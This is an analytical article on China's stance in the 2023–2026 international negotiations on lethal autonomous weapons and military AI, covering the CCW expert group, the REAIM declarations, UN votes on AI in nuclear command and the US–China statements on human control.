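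China's language on human control has changed more than its definition of it. In 2016, China dismissed "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" as vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. It now uses a similar term. In October 2026, Sun told the First Committee that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control," China Daily reported. He named human control as the first of four principles for military AI, followed by responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

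China's old objection applies equally to its new wording. Sun did not specify which systems are "relevant", or whether control means approving each strike, supervising a weapon that picks its own targets, or setting limits before launch.

Most states in the GGE came to support a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross held that IHL already implicitly requires such control and judgment, while the United States regarded them as useful ways of complying with the law. If IHL does require control, a commander who launches a weapon without it breaks the law for that reason alone. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to show that the resulting strike broke another rule, such as the rule of distinction.

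China's most consistent position has been that the talks belong in the CCW, which it called "the most appropriate forum" in its 2024 and 2025 statements and in its 2025 working paper. Most states still shared this preference in 2025, and at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 the American delegate called the CCW "the best and most credible forum", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

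There are good and bad reasons to prefer the CCW. Its members include the main military powers, which any effective treaty would need, and its meetings bring together lawyers, officers and engineers who know the subject. But it gives every member a veto, and its focus on the laws of war leaves little room for other concerns, such as police use of autonomous weapons or the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Many states welcomed the New York consultations because they could discuss these concerns there. States without a mission in Geneva can also take part more easily in New York.

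### The text of September 2026

The GGE agreed on its final report at the end of its three-year mandate. The official date is Friday 4 September 2026, though delegates recalled finishing early on Saturday morning. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The report contains "elements" that states could later use to write an instrument. Since the group worked by consensus, China accepted them too. It could have withheld its agreement until the end. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS still treated the wording as provisional, with nothing agreed until everything was agreed.

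According to 日本時事新聞, the report describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and that can kill. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

This characterisation is much broader than the one China proposed in 2018, which required a weapon to have all five traits to count as LAWS. Under the 2026 text, a loitering munition that searches a valley for any vehicle matching a stored profile counts as LAWS even if it never learns and its operator can recall it. A missile that a crew fires at a particular radar at a particular moment does not. China gave up little by accepting the broader characterisation, because it determines only which weapons the talks cover, not which ones states would ban.

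The dispute over "lethal" also ended with a fairly broad result. Almost any armed system can kill, so a test based on what a weapon can do excludes far fewer weapons than one based on what its makers intended. The capability test might still exclude a drone that only jams radios or fires a net.

To help armies comply with IHL, the report recommends several measures:

- People should operate LAWS within a responsible human chain of command.
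- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation.
- They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.
- They should guard against biased data and AI models, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The third measure is weaker than China's own condition for acceptable weapons. The drone that attacks after losing its link fails China's condition, but it could meet the GGE's measure if jamming made a recall infeasible. China accepted the weaker wording without withdrawing its own condition, and so joined a consensus under which armies would not have to meet that condition.

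The GGE could not agree on what to ban. The Red Cross pointed out in a working paper, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that the group had done little more than confirm general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support, but the final text did not include it.

Løvold calls the September report heavily watered down and blames mainly the United States and Russia. That judgement seems fair on prohibitions, but China now had the agreed characterisation it had been requesting for ten years.

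### What the review conference decided

The states that came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 had several proposals for the GGE's next mandate. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the most ambitious came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on LAWS, proposed allowing an extra year, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States wanted a much slower process that would end in a non-binding document. It argued that states could implement such a document immediately and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

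| Mandate | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The final mandate combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of days. The conference formally endorsed the GGE's September elements. Over the next two years the group will consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Its first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

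The new mandate is a modest advance because the group must now produce an instrument rather than elements of one. But the group must again reach its recommendation by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol in 2028 can prevent the group from recommending one.

Most states at the conference wanted a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98 midway through the week. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign's director said before the conference that only about a dozen states opposed one. She named Israel, Russia and the United States among them, but not China.

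At the September preparatory meeting, China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept and for "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies", in the words of the UN transcript. Other speakers were more definite. Sri Lanka wanted an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Austria and New Zealand also called for negotiations. Russia thought full compliance with existing law was enough and offered only to keep discussing separate questions. China's position was closest to Japan's, which was to keep working in the CCW towards rules that everyone could accept.

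China supported new rules in September but did not call for negotiations on a protocol. The November outcome fits that position because it keeps the work in the CCW and postpones the difficult decision on whether the rules will be legally binding.

It is less clear how hard China worked for this outcome. Løvold writes that, over the last nights, Russia and the United States weakened the text while the pro-treaty majority kept making concessions. By Friday afternoon, the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It later became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then lost that presumption. Løvold does not mention China, which is some evidence that it was not leading the opposition, but the bargaining was private and quiet resistance would have been easy to miss. The omission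 also suggests that China did not push hard for the treaty it says it supports.

### Does China want the treaty it supports?

The case against China rests mostly on timing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations in the CCW based on the GGE's text. China was not among them, although Bruun and colleagues note that the statement left open whether the instrument would be binding. A state that favours a binding treaty should find it easy to support talks on any instrument. China abstained in December 2025, and again in October 2026 after the GGE had agreed on a characterisation.

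China could correctly reply that the second condition, agreement on scope, was still unmet, because the GGE had not settled what to prohibit or restrict. But settling scope is a large part of negotiating a treaty. If states must agree on scope before negotiating, a state that dislikes the likely result can postpone the negotiations indefinitely by continuing to disagree.

China has also benefited from Russian and American objections, because under the consensus rule other states that prefer delay can stay silent and avoid blame. China's votes would look much the same whether it sincerely wanted a treaty later or was content to let Russia and the United States prevent one.

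The charitable explanation is that China does not want to be bound by a ban on autonomous weapons that its main rivals, the United States and Russia, reject. Its treaty record gives this some support. China belongs to the CCW and all five of its protocols, but it has not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines or the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Other states negotiated both bans outside the CCW, and the United States and Russia have not joined them either.

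This explains why China prefers the CCW, but it doesn't explain the abstentions very well. The 2025 and 2026 resolutions concerned talks in the CCW, where the United States and Russia have seats and vetoes. Starting negotiations there would not have bound China to anything, and it could still have refused to join a protocol its rivals rejected. If China feared that pressing two unwilling powers would wreck the forum, it could have made their participation an explicit condition. Japan did this in 2024, when it told the UN that all relevant states, including those with advanced technology, needed to take part. The conditions in China's 2025 statement concerned characterisation and scope, not membership.

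The Arms Trade Treaty also counts against this explanation. China joined it in 2020, although Russia had not signed it and the United States had not ratified it. In its 2024 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged the "relevant major arms exporter" to join. So China sometimes accepts a treaty that its rivals stay out of, at least when the treaty requires export controls rather than giving up a weapon. China's own proposed ban on autonomous weapons forbids almost nothing, so it would restrict China even less, and China could safely adopt it alone.

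A better explanation may be that China worries about what the negotiators would produce. Many of the states that want a treaty would ban far more weapons than China would. China could block such a text within the CCW, but it would have to do so openly, with some damage to its reputation among the developing countries that support the text. The majority could also take an unfinished draft to the General Assembly, or finish it outside the UN, as states did with mines and cluster munitions. A government that wants a narrow ban or none is safer delaying the negotiations than trying to control them.

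The critics are therefore right that China has avoided negotiations that might lead to a ban, but calling its support pure pretence would go too far. China has never voted against a LAWS resolution, and it accepted both the September elements and the new mandate, though it could have blocked either. It would probably join a narrow treaty that the other powers also accepted. The GGE's recommendation on legal form, due in 2028, will test this unless Russia or the United States objects first.

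## Declarations on responsible military AI: which China endorses and which it declines

The GGE deals only with weapons that choose their own targets. Armies also use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and suggest targets, and since 2023 governments have issued several non-binding declarations on military AI as a whole. China endorsed the first, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not join the US-led declaration that followed, and it declined to endorse the two later texts in the Hague series. However, it did not oppose a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against.

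### Who joined what

| Document | Sponsor and forum | Main commitments | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea; summit in The Hague | Keep humans responsible; share good practice; write national strategies | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, November 2023 | United States; outside the UN | Ten measures, including legal reviews, training, testing and ways to deactivate faulty systems | Did not join | Sponsor |
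| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea and four co-hosts; summit in Seoul | Human control over nuclear use; no AI help with WMD proliferation; human involvement in the use of force | Declined | Endorsed |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea; General Assembly | Secretary-general to collect states' views | Unconfirmed | For |
| Paris Declaration, February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris | Human control in AI-enabled weapons | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
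| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea; General Assembly | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Spain; summit in A Coruña | Legal reviews, audit trails, risk assessments, voluntary openness between states | Declined | Declined |
| Any follow-up resolution, autumn 2026 | General Assembly | Next steps after the Geneva exchanges | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

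Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states endorsed the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Some later reports get China's position wrong. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, does not count China among the endorsers at either earlier summit. But Reuters' earlier report from The Hague, published in South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, lists China among the signatories.

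The Political Declaration had 45 members when Washington launched the final version in November 2023. By March 2024 it had 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China was not among the members listed in either month's reports.

In Seoul, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China's delegation took part in the ministerial discussion but then chose not to support the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended the summit and about 30 did not sign.

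On 5 February 2026, the closing day of the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 states present signed its declaration. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research school, reports 40 signatories as of 26 February. An undated list from the host, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 and includes neither China nor the United States. Because 50 of the 85 states did not sign on the closing day, China's refusal was less conspicuous than it had been in Seoul.

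Bruun and colleagues list the five states that voted against the 2025 resolution (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and the five that abstained (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). China is on neither list, so it was almost certainly among the 167 states that voted in favour, although 16 UN members did not vote. China is not one of the main co-sponsors. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, opposed the 2025 one and warned that it could lead towards global governance of military AI.

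The Paris summit produced two documents, a statement on civil AI and a separate declaration on human control in weapons. China signed the statement on civil AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China's signature on that statement does not show whether it endorsed the weapons declaration.

### The text China endorsed and the two it declined

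| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | International law in general | Adds the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, "as applicable" | IHL and human rights law, throughout a system's life |
| Responsibility | States "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible | Responsibility can never pass to machines | States and individuals answer for acts and omissions |
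| Human control | Safeguards and human oversight | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Decision aids support human judgement; the degree of involvement depends on context |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement | Nothing |
| Spread of WMD | Nothing | Prevent AI from contributing to it | Nothing |
| Access to military AI | Nothing | Controls to keep harmful capabilities from "irresponsible actors" | Protection of data against tampering, including by terrorists |
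| Checks at home | National strategies and principles | Legal reviews, testing and monitoring, mostly for further discussion | Legal reviews, audit trails, incident reports and a responsible official |
| Openness to other states | Exchange of good practice | Confidence-building and exchange of information | Voluntary sharing of oversight arrangements; possible visits to facilities; crisis communication |
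| Other initiatives | No specific one | The US-led Political Declaration and the GGE, among others | UN resolutions and the GGE, but not the US-led declaration |

A state could endorse the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) without changing anything about its army. In the first 16 of its 25 points, the endorsing states mostly recognise, note or stress something, and in the rest they mostly invite others to do research, hold discussions or share what they know. The call also warns that an army that adopts AI too slowly may end up at a disadvantage. Its firmest part is the promise on human responsibility, and China had no objection to that idea.

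The Blueprint, which Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) reproduces, is more specific about which uses of AI are dangerous, singling out weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also refers to human rights law, which the Call to Action leaves out. This may have mattered to China, which in July 2023 had joined ten other states in complaining about the language on human rights and international humanitarian law in a UN report on information security.

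*REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry, turns the earlier principles into practical steps for defence ministries, such as assessing a system's risks before deployment, testing it for defined uses, keeping records that investigators could follow after an accident, and perhaps appointing a chief officer for responsible AI. The measures are still voluntary, and those on openness apply only where they are consistent with national security, but they are concrete enough that outsiders could ask whether an endorsing state had carried them out. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

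### The Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons

Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint deals with both uplift and command, which is rare in diplomatic texts on military AI. Its first part stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to the proliferation of WMD "by state and non-state actors". This is the closest the declarations come to the scientists' Beijing red line. It goes further than China's official warnings because it covers states as well as terrorists and is not limited to substantial help.

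But proliferation usually means the spread of weapons to those who do not have them. Read literally, the scientists' red line would also prohibit a nuclear-armed state's laboratory from using AI to improve its own warheads, which is not proliferation in this sense. China could have accepted this part without limiting its own arsenal.

The second part calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Executing" covers the launch, and "informing" covers much that happens earlier, such as the work of a missile-warning program. The clause would allow such a program as long as humans stayed involved in its critical steps.

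Fortune published AFP's story under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is misleading, since China declined a text of 20 paragraphs and did not single out the one on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so he evidently had no objection to the basic idea. China may still have objected to the word "informing", which extends to its early-warning systems, or to the clause's American origin. The United States had included almost the same sentence in the draft of its own declaration that it presented in The Hague, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*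 omits it.

In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations, although all three had endorsed the Blueprint. RSIS says every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

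### What Beijing has said

China has not officially explained either refusal. The day after the Seoul summit, Chinese state television asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, about China's attendance. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she listed five principles that the delegation had put forward: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She did not mention the Blueprint.

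*Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), published in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses Reuters and others of having "hyped" China's decision, but gives no reason for the decision either. It also quotes Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation. He said major powers should respect one another's security concerns and prevent an arms race, and all countries should assess risks and train their personnel. Most of these points are also in the Blueprint.

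Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation in A Coruña. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a newsletter report, translates the ministry's account of his remarks. Li asked countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", comply with IHL and ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control. He also wanted the UN to play its due role and rules to be based on broad consensus. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race. The account contains no criticism of the declaration China was declining to join.

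The fullest explanation is unofficial and comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, a party newspaper. According to Geopolitechs, Jin argued that terms such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI while it catches up. He also thought nobody could verify compliance.

The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement in 2023 of a vaguer text built on the same word, "responsible". Jin's argument also seems to imply that the declaration is both too empty to be worth signing and too restrictive to be safe. Both objections could hold if nobody can verify what an army does, because a loose standard of "responsible" use then mainly gives rivals a phrase to use when accusing it. The point about catching up has some merit, because a pause for testing is a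 greater disadvantage for a country that is already behind. But the Pathways also acknowledge existing asymmetries and call for technology cooperation with developing countries, which is close to what China usually requests.

### China at the Geneva exchanges

The UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI in general from 15 to 17 June 2026 in Geneva, as Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The informal exchanges, set up by resolution 80/58, were open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments.

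China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke on the first day of the UN informal exchanges. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises his speech. He called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, repeated that relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, and asked the UN to play "an appropriate role". He wanted a consensus-based governance framework with universal participation. The summary mentions no treaty, timetable or particular UN body. A delegation from a security studies centre at Tsinghua also took part (CISS, 2026).

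Shen's support for consensus limits China's support for the UN, because a General Assembly majority could adopt rules that China had voted against.

*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single forum for military AI, but GCSP expects the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. The UN's disarmament office had to summarise the discussions for the Assembly's autumn session. The REAIM summits may not continue. The A Coruña summit ended without a host for a fourth, and RSIS doubts that another outcome document would be worth the effort.

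### Four explanations for the pattern

Beijing's official statements suggest that it prefers the UN, and Jin's article adds objections to the content of the texts and distrust of the West. Another possible explanation is that China will not accept limits that Washington rejects. The table compares each explanation with the five cases in which China's position is known.

| Case | Objection to substance | Preference for the UN | Distrust of US-led or allied initiatives | Refusal to be bound without Washington |
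|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Call to Action | Explains | Fails | Fails | Explains |
| Stayed out of the Political Declaration | Explains in part | Explains | Explains | Fails |
| Declined the Blueprint | Explains | Explains | Explains | Fails |
| Did not oppose resolution 80/58 | Explains | Explains | Fails | Hardly applies |
| Declined the Pathways | Explains | Explains | Explains in part | Explains |

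#### Objection to substance

Human control is probably not why China declined the two texts, because Li's demand that relevant weapons always remain under human control is stricter than the wording of either. Human rights law is a more likely reason, since both texts mention it and the Call to Action, which China endorsed, does not.

The Blueprint's controls against "irresponsible actors" may also have deterred China from endorsing it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly because the Chinese military could use them, so Beijing could read the clause as approval of such restrictions. This is an inference, and it applies only to 2024, because the Pathways contain neither that clause nor the one on nuclear weapons, and China still declined to endorse them. China's army publishes little about its systems, so the provisions on audit trails, oversight arrangements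 and visits are more likely reasons in 2026.

An explanation based on the texts' substance fits the table well, but partly because nearly every text contains something a government could dislike, and China has not said what it disliked. The Political Declaration is the hardest case to explain this way. Its ten measures are mostly about legal review, training, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and China's own conditions for acceptable autonomous weapons are stricter on deactivation. China may have disliked the promise to release information on how each state carries out the measures.

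#### Preference for the UN

In the General Assembly, China accepted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea, the two countries that founded REAIM, after turning down the Blueprint that they and others had presented in Seoul. This suggests that the forum matters more than the sponsor, though the two texts also differed in content. The resolution only arranged three days of talks, while the Blueprint set out principles.

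China does not refuse declarations merely because they come from outside the UN. In The Hague, it endorsed the Call to Action even though it was already recommending work through the UN. It also signed the Paris statement on civil AI, which was also produced outside the UN.

The Blueprint's timing also makes it hard to explain China's refusal as an effort to protect a UN process. When China declined it in September 2024, the General Assembly had not yet adopted any resolution on military AI beyond LAWS. RSIS rejects the idea that REAIM and the UN track compete, since the same countries lead both and use the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. China also abstained when the Assembly took up AI in nuclear command, so a UN setting is evidently not enough to win its support if it dislikes what a text would require.

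#### Distrust of US-led or allied initiatives

This is the most natural explanation for China's absence from the Political Declaration. The United States wrote the first draft, invited others to join and hosted the first meeting of members. China would have had to join a group that its main rival had set up and take part in its further discussions as a latecomer. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reports analysts' less flattering view that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

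The same reasoning helps explain why China declined to endorse the Blueprint. South Korea is an American ally, and the text acknowledges the US-led declaration by name. South Korean officials said the content of the two documents largely overlapped, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. By then, China could reasonably suspect that REAIM was becoming a way to spread American standards.

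But the Netherlands and South Korea were just as closely allied with Washington in February 2023, when China endorsed their first text, and in December 2025, when it did not oppose their resolution. The explanation is even weaker for A Coruña. Spain is an American ally, but the United States also declined to sign, and the text no longer mentions the US declaration. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both powers sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. They attribute the fall in support partly to strains between Washington and its allies, which made states wary of signing anything the great powers might oppose.

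#### Refusal to be bound without Washington

In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will ignore them. That could explain why China declined the A Coruña text, which the United States also declined, but it cannot explain why China did not support the Blueprint or the Political Declaration, both of which the United States supported.

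China signed the Paris statement on civil AI without the United States, which is a further counterexample, though a weak one because the statement does not cover military AI. More basically, none of the declarations is legally binding. A government that endorsed one could drop the commitment if its rival pulled ahead, so it would lose little by going first.

#### Specific texts and the power to block them

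The explanation that best fits China's choices is that it will endorse a general text almost anywhere but prefers to negotiate specific ones where it can block what it dislikes. The GGE's elements of September 2026 support this reading. They recommend a responsible chain of command and safeguards against biased data, as the Pathways do, and China accepted them seven months after declining the Pathways. The comparison is not exact, since the elements cover only LAWS and do not yet commit any state. But China could have held up the whole GGE report over one sentence, whereas in REAIM other states can publish a text without its agreement, and it can only withhold its name. The Call to Action also fits, because its requests were so modest that China had hardly anything to block.

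## Human control: what Beijing has promised and what its military is building

Chinese diplomats list human control as the first of their principles for military AI, but the phrase can refer to three promises: that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons, that humans will be involved in major military decisions, or, most broadly, that every weapon will stay under human control. China itself has made the nuclear promise and a slightly qualified version of the promise about all weapons. The promise about major decisions comes from an American official's account of a meeting with Xi in November 2026, and China's account of the meeting does not include it.

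### What each promise asks of a commander and a machine

| Promise | What a human must do | What a machine must not do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Order or start a nuclear attack | Who or what warns of an attack and proposes targets |
| Humans are involved in major military decisions | Take part in the decision to begin a major operation | Begin one on its own | What counts as major; the individual strikes that follow |
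| Every weapon stays under human control | Supervise each weapon, or at least be able to stop it | Carry on attacking when nobody can stop it | How close the supervision must be |

The nuclear promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A state could replace an officer in Petrov's role with a program and still keep the promise, because its leader would make the final decision. But the leader would have only minutes to decide, based on a warning that no human had checked.

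A person can be "involved" in a decision without making it. Suppose a general approves an offensive that a program has planned, and the plan includes 1,000 loitering munitions that pick their own targets. The army has kept its promise because the general was involved in the major decision, even though no human helped choose the 1,000 targets.

The promise about weapons would require much more of the same general. Under China's 2022 paper, a weapon is acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time, so someone would have to be able to stop each munition. No army could meet that standard for everything it fires, because nobody can recall an artillery shell. Chinese officials usually promise control over "relevant" weapon systems, and they need some such qualifier. Control over a shell aimed at a known position can reasonably mean deciding to fire it, but control has to mean more for a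 weapon that finds its own target. Otherwise, every weapon that a human switches on would count as being under human control.

A state can keep one promise about human control and break another. If a computer started a nuclear launch and an officer had two minutes to cancel it, the missiles would be under human control in a loose sense, but the computer would have made the decision to launch. A state could also reserve every nuclear decision for its president and still use drones that keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators.

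### The statement by Biden and Xi

Xi made the nuclear promise with President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had not said this before. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn.

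The promise did not require either side to drop any known plan. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that nobody feared AI would soon be given control of nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control over nuclear use "a good place to start".

Xi's statement still has some value, especially for China, because it rules out fully automatic nuclear retaliation. Beijing's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so its arsenal has to survive an attack and then retaliate. A government in that position might worry that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order, and automatic retaliation would be one solution. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system partly to deal with this problem.

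The Lima statement's wording is narrower than American policy was at the time. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that in October 2024 Biden reaffirmed that a human should stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The REAIM Blueprint that China declined in September 2024 used the same two verbs. The Lima statement includes neither, so it would allow a warning program to work without human checks.

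Biden and Xi also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That commitment covers conventional weapons too, but it is too vague for anyone to show that a particular weapon breaks it.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

A year later, China had a chance to support a stronger text. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), makes three main requests:

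- States should maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.
- Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so should publish policies and doctrines affirming this control and putting it into effect. These should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States should tell relevant forums about the measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
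- Governments should develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in the existing disarmament forums.

The Assembly used the verb "demands" for the first request, but its resolutions do not bind states. Besides the fear of a machine that launches missiles, its reasons include the risks that AI could shorten the time for a response and that a model could hallucinate or mislead people who trust its output too readily. A leader with full control over a decision could still make a disastrous one based on misleading output.

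China abstained on the resolution, the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states not to vote against it. India and Pakistan also abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists Britain, France, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea among the opponents.

China's reasons for abstaining are unconfirmed, but the resolution's text suggests some. The preamble quotes the statement by Biden and Xi with approval and urges other states to make similar declarations, so a vote against would have looked odd. A vote in favour would have meant supporting two requests that go beyond what Xi had promised. The first, for human control over command and communications systems, covers much more than the final decision. The second would have put China under pressure to publish a doctrine for implementing human control, which the single sentence agreed in Lima hardly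 provides. China says little in public about how its nuclear command works, and secrecy helps to protect a force much smaller than the American or Russian one. China may also have wanted a reference to no first use, which the resolution lacks.

The abstention is weak evidence against the nuclear promise itself. Britain and France voted no, even though the preamble also quotes their long-standing policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. A nuclear power can evidently accept the principle without wanting the General Assembly to supervise it. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds the resolution limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

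### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to launch talks on AI. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration and cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions of the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh covers a China-US AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. According to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the same two things in nearly the same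 words, but called AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

Neither government's text on the dialogue mentions weapons or human control, or defines an "incident". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese ministry lists it apart from the eight results.

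An accident with an autonomous weapon could be hard to resolve through either an AI incident channel or a military hotline. Suppose a Chinese drone loses its link and hits an American ship. Washington would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the strike. The AI incident channel could help only if the person who answers can reach the officers responsible for the drone, and the announcement does not specify who that person would be. A military hotline would reach the officers more directly, but they might not know why the software had picked the ship.

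### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him at length. China's account of the meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website.

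| | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| Human role | Humans "always be involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Who committed to it | Both presidents agreed | Xi said both countries should ensure it |
| Military detail | No autonomy for "major military actions" | None |

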